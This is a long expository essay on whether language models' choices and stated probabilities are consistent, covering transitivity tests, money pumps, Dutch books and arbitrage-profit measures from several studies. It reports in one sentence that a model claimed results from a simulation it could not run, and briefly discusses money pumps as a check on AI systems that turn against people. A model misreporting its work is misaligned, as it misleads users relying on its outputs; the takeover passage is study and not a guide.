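For a human comparison, Echenique and colleagues used supermarket records from 494 households in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods. This allows about 4 × 10²⁵ possible circles, so they checked only circles of two, three or four purchases. Of the 494 households, 396 contradicted themselves at least once, but the typical index was only about 6 per cent of food spending, or \$12.80 in an average month. Unrecorded coupon discounts could explain contradictions this small. The statistical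 test did not reject perfect consistency for any household, although its design made rejection difficult.

They also simulated households that divided the same budgets among products at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP, so an agent can evidently obey it without having any preferences.

### What happens when language models choose

Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now several generations old, to divide budgets in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average Afriat index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people score in similar experiments. But each task had only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. Wen (2025) later found that assigning a model a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made its choices substantially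 less consistent.

Most later tests leave out prices and ask for choices between pairs. This creates a difficulty, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Let P(A, B) be the probability that it picks A when offered A and B. Researchers have replaced transitivity with several conditions on these probabilities:

| Condition | Requirement | What a violation rules out |
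|---|---|---|
| No majority cycle | If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are at least ½, so is P(A, C) | A utility function that predicts the model's more frequent answers |
| Mixture of rankings | P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) is at most 1 | A model that draws a consistent ranking at random for each answer |
| One ranking plus noise | If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are at least ½, P(A, C) is at least as large as the larger of them | A model with one fixed ranking and independent random errors |

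*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested the first two conditions on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The gambles came from five sets used in psychology experiments on human transitivity. In one pair, the models chose between a 7-in-24 chance of \$5.00 and an 8-in-24 chance of \$4.75. They made 60,000 choices in total, across six formats, both orders of each pair and ten random seeds. Each question started afresh, so no answer could influence another.

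Of 600 statistical tests, 300 for each condition, only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation. Ten of these were for the mixture condition and one was for a majority cycle. All 11 came from model versions fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of them occurred when the odds were shown as percentages and the prizes with dollar signs, a format that doesn't change what the gambles are worth.

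The untuned versions' clean record is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both orders of each pair. A model that always picked the gamble listed first would score exactly one half on every pair and pass both tests.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured this sort of bias separately in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They offered twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, pairs of investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter. None favored a portfolio with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative. If a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it usually also preferred the first to the third. Eleven models did so at least 95 per cent of the time, and Claude 4.5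 Haiku did so 86 per cent of the time.

The models were much less consistent about things that should not have mattered. If options A and B describe the same portfolio, an unbiased model should choose each letter half the time. On a scale from 0 (always choosing the same letter) to 1 (an even split), nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Adding a third portfolio worse than both others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Scores for keeping these odds stable, again out of 1, ranged from 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

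Buchanan and Foster consider the letter bias harmless, since a model choosing between identical portfolios ends up with the same thing either way. That is true if nobody charges for the choice. For the transitivity test, they averaged each answer over both orders to cancel the bias, but a trader can pick the order. If a model favors whichever option comes first, the trader can always put the portfolio that the model doesn't hold at the top of the list and ask a small fee for each swap. The experiment didn't test whether the models would pay. They all turned down clearly worse portfolios, but a fee of 0.01% is much harder to notice than the differences in the experiment, where returns varied in steps of one percentage point.

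### One ranking or several

Researchers often treat a model's contradictory answers as random errors around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They asked the models which of two American cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people should be sacrificed to a runaway car. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

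Chawla and colleagues then measured how far the answers departed from the condition that choices based on one ranking plus noise should meet, and compared this with the departures that chance would produce. In nearly every combination of model and task, the departures were too large for chance to explain. They remained when the researchers looked only at answers to the same wording in the same order. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

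A model can violate this condition without its preferences forming a circle. If it picks A over B nine times in ten, B over C nine times in ten and A over C eight times in ten, it fails the condition even though its most frequent choices are transitive. This is one reason Chawla and colleagues found inconsistency almost everywhere, while Song and colleagues found almost none.

Chawla and colleagues propose an explanation based on voting. A committee whose members each have a consistent ranking can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority vote. A language model learns from text by millions of people who disagree, and may answer from a different point of view each time. In choices about which people to sacrifice, a mixture of rankings fitted most of the models better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings on this task ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for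 DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human respondents. But Gemma 4's answers also failed the test for one ranking plus noise, so switching between rankings can't fully explain the inconsistency.

It is unclear to what extent better models avoid these problems. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and a 2026 study by Ajayi and colleagues, who found that substantial inconsistency remains. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their models' choices to a single ranking plus noise, an assumption that Chawla and colleagues reject. Tak and colleagues (2026) found that models violate the axioms much less when they reason longer before answering. The studies by Song and colleagues and by Buchanan and Foster allowed no reasoning, so their results may be a poor guide to current systems that reason before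 answering.

### From inconsistent answers to lost money

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) studied how inconsistency in language models can be exploited. According to Andrews, they constructed trades that extract value from models with circular preferences, and bets that guarantee a profit against models with inconsistent probabilities. They also considered how to correct a model's outputs afterwards to prevent this exploitation.

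A trader can also profit from a model without circular preferences if the model's answers are random. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of picking A over B each time it is asked, and a one-cent fee doesn't change this. The trader repeatedly offers to swap the item the model holds for the other one, and charges a cent per swap. In the long run the model holds A 60 per cent of the time, and accepts 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of the offers. A hundred offers cost it 48 cents on average, and it still has only A or B. If it picked A 99 per cent of the time, it would lose only about 2 cents.

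A model with a high transitivity score can therefore still lose money, because researchers calculate the score from the model's more frequent answers, while this trader profits from the less frequent ones. The owner can stop this loss by setting the model to always give its most probable answer. The model will then lose money only where its most probable answers themselves form a cycle.

### Does predicting words make a model exploitable?

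Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that such circles are unavoidable. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then outputs either the most probable word or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. Goldstein makes two assumptions about these probabilities. One is semantic coherence, which means that they follow from how likely the model takes the claims themselves to be. The chance of answering "yes" to "Is A true?", for instance, must equal the chance of answering "no" to "Is A not true?". The other is that the model is uncertain, and spreads its probability over several possible rankings of its options. In his example, the rankings, from best to worst, have these probabilities:

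| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When asked to choose between A and B, the model gives A a probability of 0.6, the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put A above B (0.4 + 0.2). B likewise has a probability of 0.6 against C, and C has 0.6 against A. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and a trader can charge it for each swap in this cycle.

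Goldstein attributes the circular preferences to the difference between picking the most probable answer and picking the most valuable option. Someone unsure which of the four rankings was right could instead give each option two points for first place and one for second, and average over the rankings. Preferences based on these averages can't be circular, because each option has a single score. A, B and C would each get exactly one point, so this person would be indifferent among them and wouldn't pay for any swap.

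The example works, but Goldstein makes the stronger claim that a model with enough uncertainty must have circular preferences among some three options. This is false for a model that gives its most probable answer. Suppose the rankings are A, B, C with probability 0.4, B, A, C with 0.3 and B, C, A with 0.3. No ranking has a majority, but B beats A with probability 0.6, A beats C with 0.7 and B always beats C, so the most probable answers are transitive, with B first, A second and C third.

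The claim still fails when more rankings are added. A model could give each option a fixed score and make the odds between any two options depend only on the difference in their scores. It would spread its probability over every possible ranking, but its most probable answer would always be the option with the higher score. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to behave in roughly this way, making its odds between portfolios follow a chosen utility function, and its choices closely matched the intended attitudes to risk. Probabilities over words can therefore track value, at least in a narrow domain.

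It is also doubtful that real models are semantically coherent. Most of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested gave the same portfolio very different probabilities depending on the letter that labeled it. Goldstein considers whether a model could avoid circular choices by violating semantic coherence in a more useful way, for instance by settling A against B and B against C first and then making its answer on A against C fit. He replies that this would make the model worse at predicting human text, and that training rewards accurate prediction. His reply is reasonable for the first stage of training, but developers then train models further for other purposes. Andrews suggests adding a penalty for inconsistency at that later stage, based on measures such as Afriat's index.

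The measured results support part of the argument. For most of the Llama models, the mixture of rankings described the choices better than the condition against majority cycles did, and Goldstein's example is a mixture of rankings. But Song and colleagues found only one majority cycle in 300 tests, far fewer than expected if mixtures routinely produced circles. The GPT-OSS example shows that circles do occur. How often they occur seems to depend on the model and the subject, so it has to be measured by experiment rather than inferred from the architecture.

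Goldstein's conclusion is much better supported for a model that draws its answers at random. Two rankings that each have a nonzero probability are enough to support it, because the model can answer from one ranking now and the other a moment later.

### The model or the conversation

All this assumes that the model answers each question separately. Within a single conversation, the model sees everything said so far when it answers a new question. Once it has chosen A over B and B over C, a capable model could work out that only A over C is consistent with its earlier answers. Goldstein accepts that nothing in the architecture prevents this. He suggests that each conversation might then count as a separate agent, whose preferences depend on how it happened to answer the first few questions. He compares this to resolute choice, the strategy of sticking to a plan.

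*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises the related difficulty that revealed-preference theory presumes a single agent makes all the choices. Song and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster put every question in a separate session, so their results describe the model but don't show how consistent it is within a conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers might choose more consistently, or it might ignore them. Song and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

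A trader can profit from inconsistent choices made in separate conversations if they all draw on the same account. Suppose a company's model trades from one account in a thousand separate conversations, and the account holds item A. The trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar in one conversation, B for C and a dollar in another, and A for B and a dollar in a third, and the model accepts each offer. The model makes only one choice in each conversation, so it never contradicts itself within one, but the company has paid \$3 to get back A. With a shared record of trades, the model could check in the third conversation whether it was buying back something the company had just given up.

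Goldstein sees a possible safeguard in this weakness. He suggests that if powerful AI systems turned against people, people might use money pumps to take away the systems' resources, and that short conversations would prevent the systems' preferences from becoming consistent. The proposal works only if the systems keep trading without a shared record of past trades, but a system able to acquire large resources and resist its owners could probably keep such a record.

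## Dutch books: guaranteed losses from inconsistent probabilities

A language model that answers each question in a separate conversation can give contradictory probabilities as well as contradictory preferences. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely China was to blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and in another chat how likely it was not to. The model answered 35 per cent and 88 per cent. If the model bought one-dollar bets at these prices, a bettor could sell it both for \$1.23 and would have to pay back exactly \$1, whichever happened.

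A Dutch book is a set of bets like these, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together lose whatever happens.

### De Finetti's theorem

According to de Finetti's theorem, an agent is open to a Dutch book exactly when its credences are incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields all of them. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) presents the theorem as a game. The agent posts a price p for each claim, and the bettor picks a stake b, positive to buy a bet from the agent and negative to sell one. On each claim, the bettor gains b(X − p) and the agent loses the same amount, where X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that gives the bettor a positive total gain in every outcome.

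Coherent credences are safe because they come from a probability distribution under which X is p on average. Under that distribution, each bet gains the bettor nothing on average, and neither does any finite set of bets. A set that made money in every outcome would also make money on average, so no such set exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this half of the theorem to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.

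For the other half, the bettor needs a set of bets for each rule of probability that an agent might break. If the agent's price for a bet is negative, the agent will pay someone to take a bet that can't lose money. If the agent has a credence of 0.95 in something certain, the bettor buys a one-dollar bet on it from the agent for 95 cents and collects the dollar. The remaining rule is that when two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the separate credences. If the separate credences add up to more than that, the bettor sells the agent the two separate bets and buys the combined one. The payouts cancel in every outcome, and the bettor keeps the difference in price. If they add up to less, the bettor reverses all three bets.

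These recipes assume that the agent has a credence in every claim they use. A more general argument treats a set of credences as a point in space, with one coordinate for each claim. Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for each true claim and a 0 for each false one. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of these outcome points, and together they form a convex shape, which has no dents or holes. If the agent's point lies outside this shape, a flat surface can separate the two, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the stakes for a Dutch book.

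### Measuring the loss

Doubling every stake doubles the agent's guaranteed loss, so a useful score has to divide that loss by the size of the bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treat each bet as an investment by both sides. An agent that buys a one-dollar bet for 60 cents puts up 60 cents, and the bettor who sells it puts up the other 40. The score can then divide the guaranteed loss by either side's contribution.

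In one of Schervish and colleagues' examples, an agent has credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The choice of divisor affects both the score and the best way to bet:

| Divisor | Bets the bettor should sell | Guaranteed gain divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| What the bettor puts up | The first two | 0.30 / 0.70 = 3/7 |
| What the agent puts up | All three | 0.50 / 1.50 = 1/3 |
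| The total staked by both | All three | 0.50 / 3 = 1/6 |

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, divide by the total staked and call the result the arbitrage profit. Let p_i be the agent's credence in claim i. List the possible outcomes finely enough that each one settles every claim, and let M_ij be 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The arbitrage profit is the largest t for which there are stakes b_i satisfying

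Σ_i b_i · (M_ij − p_i) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

The first condition makes t a guaranteed gain, and the second caps the total staked at one dollar. Splitting each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves quickly when there aren't too many outcomes.

The same number measures how far the credences are from being coherent. Suppose someone may adjust every credence, and wants to make the set coherent while keeping the largest single adjustment as small as possible. That smallest possible largest adjustment is the arbitrage profit:

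min over π of max over i of |Σ_j M_ij · π_j − p_i|,

where π ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes.

This follows from the minimax theorem. The bettor's gain in the worst outcome equals the lowest average gain over all distributions π, because one π puts all its weight on the worst outcome. The bettor is therefore playing a zero-sum game against an opponent who picks π, and by the theorem the result is the same if the opponent picks first. The bettor then does best by putting the whole dollar on the claim whose credence is furthest from its probability under π, which earns that gap on average. The opponent therefore picks the π that minimizes the largest gap.

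In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model estimated how a stock would move the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. A bettor who stakes a third of a dollar on each claim can buy the two separate ranges for 26.11 cents and sell the combined range for 27.22 cents. If the return lands in either range, the bettor collects and pays out the same amount, and otherwise nobody collects anything. The bettor therefore makes 1.11 cents per dollar staked in every case. The smallest adjustments that would make the probabilities coherent are to raise each of the first two by 0.0111 and lower the third by the same amount.

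Because the score is the largest adjustment needed, it is a poor indicator of how widespread the inconsistency is. An agent with one inconsistent trio of credences can yield the same arbitrage profit as an agent with fifty such trios. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel, 2015) argues for a measure of overall incoherence, and examines normalized Dutch book losses and distances to the nearest coherent credences as candidates.

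### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date, from August to December 2025. They gave models the stock's previous 60 daily returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. Each question covered a different combination of ranges, excluding none and all four, which made 14 questions per stock-day. The models answered each question in a separate session, as they would if the questions came from different users.

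OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average arbitrage profit of the 15 models, at 0.0021. A bettor could have made at least a tenth of a cent per dollar staked against it on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and at least a full cent on six. Rounding can't explain these profits, because the models answered to four decimal places, so rounding accounts for at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.1994, which is almost a hundred times as much. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and generally more capable than GPT-OSS-120B, were among the models in between.

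Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, perhaps because nobody can forecast daily returns very well. But the more coherent models were generally also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Arbitrage profit differed significantly for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the Brier score differed significantly for only 32.

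Incoherence increased when questions were linked. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks, adding questions about both at once raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024. Part of a rise like this is automatic, since extra questions can't reduce a bettor's opportunities, so they also compared sets of eight questions each. In the linked sets, four joint probabilities (for two stocks) or two (for two days) had to add up to the probability of a single event, such as the first stock landing in its lowest range. In the other sets, the joint questions were spread across different events. The linked sets were more incoherent by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days.

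Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added a note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a comment that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the arbitrage profit by an order of magnitude. One of the two most harmful notes mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent, probably because such a figure pulls every answer toward it. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite both move toward 70 per cent, their sum moves away from 100.

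Giving the model useful information, such as the company's name and a recent headline, increased the incoherence. So did instructing it to count past returns in each range and then apply judgment. Giving it the counts reduced the incoherence.

Asking all 14 questions in a single query almost eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95 per cent of the answers were identical across five attempts. The model's contradictions were therefore mostly stable, unlike the random switching between answers that a trader exploits in repeated swaps, so a bettor could look for them in advance and bet against them later. The model's owner could avoid most of the contradictions by asking related questions together, but would need to know which questions are related before anyone asks them.

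### What consistency says about accuracy

Researchers can calculate an arbitrage profit without knowing any outcomes, which makes it useful for questions about the distant future. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore built a set of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028. They also ran checks on questions that had already resolved, to test whether consistency predicts accuracy.

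Their bettor faces a different kind of limit. Stakes have no cap, but the price moves against the bettor with every purchase, under a rule known as a logarithmic market maker. A bettor who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if it turns out to be true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it turns out to be false. For a claim and its negation, with credences x and y, the largest guaranteed profit is

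−2 log( √(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y) ).

The score is about 0.01 for credences of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.0001 for 0.5 and 0.51. An error a tenth of the size therefore gives a hundredth of the score, so small random variation has little effect. The same error scores higher near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their score is about 0.057. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both pairs that miss by 0.1.

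Paleka and colleagues tested ten logical rules on 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On more than half the questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke the negation rule at least as badly as if it had given an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. Across models, the average arbitrage score had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. The correlations were highest for checks on conditional probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.71. For negation, they were 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy may therefore reflect differences in the models' general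 ability.

The researchers replaced each of GPT-4o mini's answers to related questions with the nearest consistent figure. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rule used for the correction, but it didn't reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a known result that moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones, measured by straight-line distance, lowers the total squared error in every possible outcome. The reduction is at least the square of the distance moved, but that distance is usually small. In the stock example, each of three credences moves by 0.0111, so the guaranteed improvement is about 0.0001 per question, compared with Brier scores of around 0.2. The guarantee also covers only the total across the related questions, so the forecast for any one of them can get worse.

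### Separate chats and changes of mind

Filbry and colleagues treat Dutch books as a yes-or-no test. They count every violation equally, whatever its size, because a bettor can multiply any guaranteed gain by raising the stakes. This suits their purpose of finding out whether a model's answers form a probability distribution at all, but it is less useful for comparing models. GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small 3.2 both fail the test, though a bettor makes almost a hundred times as much per dollar from one as from the other.

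They tested three requirements, with ten scenarios for each: the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, a claim must be at least as likely as any claim that implies it, and two wordings of the same claim must get the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the second requirement when, in separate chats, it gave a 60 per cent probability that Russia would control at least 70 per cent of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80 per cent probability that it would control at least 75 per cent.

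Violation rates in separate chats exceeded 50 per cent for almost every combination of model and requirement. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, Gemini's rate fell to 10 per cent, and Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B failed in only one of 30 scenarios. The models could evidently follow the rules, but in separate chats they had no record of their earlier answers to check new ones against.

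An agent whose credences are coherent at every moment can still lose for certain if it changes them in the wrong way. Rabinowicz gives an example by the philosopher David Christensen. An agent suspects that it will later lose too much confidence in a claim A. It thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its credence in A will fall to a half or less, and that even then A would be 75 per cent likely. A bettor proceeds as follows:

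1. The agent buys a bet for \$1 that pays \$5 if its credence does fall that far.
2. It also buys a bet on A for \$15 that pays \$20, with a refund if its credence doesn't fall that far.
3. If its credence does fall, the bettor buys back the bet on A for \$10, which the agent now considers at least a fair price.

If the credence doesn't fall, the agent loses the first dollar and gets its \$15 back. If it does fall, the agent gains \$4 on the first bet and loses \$5 on the second. Either way, the agent loses a dollar overall. Similar Dutch books work against an agent that learns from evidence by a rule other than Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

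The rest of Filbry and colleagues' study tested whether models follow Bayes' rule. In one problem about invented proteins, the evidence made one of four candidates 96.7 per cent likely. Gemma 4 31B gave it 64.3 per cent with reasoning turned off and the correct figure with reasoning turned on. Harder problems had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these by reasoning alone, and in one case reported the results of a simulation it had no means of running. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answers. So a model that reasons and has the right tools can avoid this kind of loss within a single conversation, at least on problems like these.

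### Bettors who can combine only a few claims

Checking a large set of credences for every possible Dutch book is impractical. With n unrelated claims there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and the linear program needs a condition for each one. A hundred claims give about 10³⁰ conditions. Andrews and Sarkar avoided the problem by dividing each day's returns into four ranges, so even four days had only 256 outcomes.

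No method is likely to check coherence efficiently in every case. Suppose an agent is certain of each statement on a long list, where each has a form like "A or not B or C". Its credences are coherent only if all the statements can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Checking coherence is also NP-complete, so a method that was always efficient would show that P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe.

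Dragonevskiy's solution is to limit the bettor to sets of at most k claims linked by a known rule of inference. When k is 2, the bettor can combine a claim with its negation, or two wordings of the same claim. When k is 3, the bettor can also use conjunctions ("A", "B" and "A and B") and chains such as "X is taller than Y", "Y is taller than Z" and "X is taller than Z". The check is easy because a hundred claims contain only 161,700 trios, each with at most eight outcomes. An agent's grade is the largest profit available to the bettor at a given k. This profit never falls as k increases, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit when the bettor can use every claim.

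The stock example shows what a higher k adds. A bettor limited to two claims can't guarantee a profit, because credences of 0.4000 and 0.3833 are possible for two separate ranges, and each is lower than the 0.8167 for the combined range. The inconsistency appears only when all three are compared. Dragonevskiy proposes using these grades to define how well a model understands a vocabulary, though only in the sense of knowing which claims follow from which. Logical induction limits its traders by computing time rather than by number of claims.

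### One claim, two contexts

Dragonevskiy also proved that a model which predicts its training text perfectly can be open to a Dutch book. Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts of the text. One always asserts a certain claim and writes formally 80 per cent of the time, while the other always denies it and writes informally 80 per cent of the time. When asked about the claim in formal language, the perfect predictor gives it a probability of 80 per cent, the chance that the first author is writing. When asked informally, it gives 20 per cent. A bettor buys a one-dollar bet on the claim for 20 cents in informal language and sells one for 80 cents in formal language. The payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 60 cents, or 30 cents per dollar staked.

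If the first author writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the second writes informally with the same probability, the two prices differ by ρ. More data or a larger model can't remove this difference, because the predictions are already perfect. The model's credences can still be coherent within each style.

The predictor arguably makes no mistake, because style really is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but points out that once the model is in use, the person asking chooses the style, and that choice is no evidence about whether the claim is true. The theorem therefore shows a mismatch between what the training rewards and what users need. It applies to models trained only to predict text. Developers usually train models further before release, so researchers have to measure how much of the mismatch remains.

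Dragonevskiy tested four small open-weight models, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and SmolLM3, and planned to end the project if the median arbitrage profit on basic logical patterns, within a single question format, was below 0.05 for every model. No model's median exceeded 0.024, but Dragonevskiy then compared answers across formats and found larger inconsistencies. A bettor who compared answers to a yes-or-no question in Russian with answers to a true-or-false question in English could make an average of 0.151 per dollar staked from the smallest Qwen model and 0.064 from the largest. The largest model's answers depended on the format mainly where it didn't know the facts. It was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but the median profit was 0.43 on comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths.

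### Training against a bettor

If a bettor's profit measures how inconsistent a model's probabilities are, developers can train the model to reduce that profit. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model to answer factual questions correctly, and in half the runs added a penalty equal to the most a bettor could make using at most two claims. The bettor could pair a claim with its negation or pair two formats of the same claim. On new claims, the median profit from betting on a claim and its negation was 0.331 without the penalty and 0.003 with it.

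Two of the four penalized runs achieved this by sacrificing accuracy. Their answers to questions requiring a short chain of inference were no better than guessing. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this collapse. In one, every credence moved to about 0.5, which satisfies the negation rule and is the same in every format. In the other, the credences were extreme and consistent with one another but unrelated to the facts.

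A further experiment added a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the median profit from negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for models trained only on the task. The average profit across formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 for the task-only models. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85 per cent, slightly above the task-only models' 83 per cent. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability.

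Dragonevskiy trained models with the squared-error penalty alone to find out which penalty was responsible. This cut the negation profit to 0.118 but left the profit across formats at 0.137, no better than ordinary training. The result fits the theorem, since scoring each answer separately doesn't involve comparing the prices of one claim in two contexts.

Training against bets on two claims also improved consistency on some patterns that need three, which Dragonevskiy had predicted it wouldn't. Consistency on transitive chains, such as the one about height, improved in all ten of the later runs, though the training didn't help with conjunctions in the first experiment. The method also worked on Microsoft's Phi-3.5, a model from a different family. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one run in four collapsed with the original settings, but none collapsed in a small follow-up with adjusted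 penalties.

These experiments used template sentences, and the program had a complete list of the logical relations between them. Ordinary text has no such list, so a bettor would have to discover which claims are logically related. As a first step toward this, Dragonevskiy trained a small network to divide its stakes between four real opportunities and four decoys, without telling it which were which. It learned to put 75 per cent of its money on the real ones, up from about half.

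### Do bets reveal beliefs?

Many philosophers doubt that a credence is a price. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who must post odds on a statement they know is either logically true or logically false, without knowing which. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes them to a certain loss. They may do better to guess and post 0 or 1, even though their evidence supports something in between, so the best price can differ from the most reasonable credence. An incoherent agent can also avoid the loss by declining to bet, and could even be certain to gain if an incompetent bookmaker took the wrong side of every bet.

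Rabinowicz objects that the Dutch book argument assumes too much about the agents it is meant to criticize. The usual explanation of why someone with a credence of 0.6 should accept a price of 60 cents is that the bet is then worth nothing on average. That matters to an agent that maximizes expected utility, but an agent with incoherent credences doesn't do so. He adds that an agent could find each bet fair and still refuse the package without any error in logic, since a package's value need not equal the sum of its parts' values. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that Dutch book arguments rely on a connection between beliefs and preferences, though preferences aren't clearly relevant to whether a belief is reasonable.

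These are good reasons not to treat a possible loss as proof of an irrational belief. They matter less when the arbitrage profit is used to measure incoherence, because it equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. Anyone who distrusts bets can calculate that distance instead and get the same number.

It is also uncertain whether a language model's stated probabilities express beliefs at all. Andrews and Sarkar claim only to measure the coherence of a model's responses. Even reading the responses correctly can be difficult. In one of Dragonevskiy's early runs, a Cyrillic letter labeling an answer option matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the model's apparent answers. The resulting Dutch books came from this error in the experiment, not from the model. But the responses are what matter to a company whose model quotes prices to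 customers, because a bettor can trade on those prices whatever the model believes.

### The dogmatic forecaster

Credences can be coherent and still wildly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. The forecaster's credences come from a probability distribution that puts all its weight on a single absurd outcome, so no set of questions about stocks will produce a Dutch book. Dragonevskiy makes the same point with the example of a coherent flat-earther.

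The forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything is easier to catch. These answers pass the negation and paraphrase checks, as Paleka and colleagues note, but they fail on questions about three outcomes of which only one can happen. On Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions, a bettor could sell this forecaster a bet on each of the four ranges for \$2 in total and pay back \$1. That is a profit of 0.25 per dollar staked, more than the bettor could make from any of the 15 models. A more varied set of questions therefore exposes a forecaster whose answers are uninformative, but not one who is dogmatic.

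Betting against the dogmatist would be very profitable for someone who knew more about stocks, but a test of rationality has to exclude that bettor, just as it excludes a bookmaker who already knows the result of the race. Detecting dogmatism requires comparing forecasts with what happens, as the Brier score does.

Real models can become dogmatic. Dragonevskiy found that the largest Qwen model looked almost perfectly coherent within a single format, but was also close to certain about nearly everything, including claims about fictional people and objects. Some of its apparent coherence therefore reflected overconfidence rather than good judgment. SmolLM3 was more confident about real things than about invented ones, as it should be.

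The 0.91 rank correlation between coherence and accuracy comes from models that, as far as anyone has reported, weren't trained to minimize arbitrage profit. Once developers train for this, the correlation may disappear, as it did in the runs where models learned to be consistent without being accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn of this and suggest having an adversary choose new consistency checks that the model is likely to fail. Empty answers would then be less likely to pass, but a dogmatic model with consistent but wrong probabilities would still pass.

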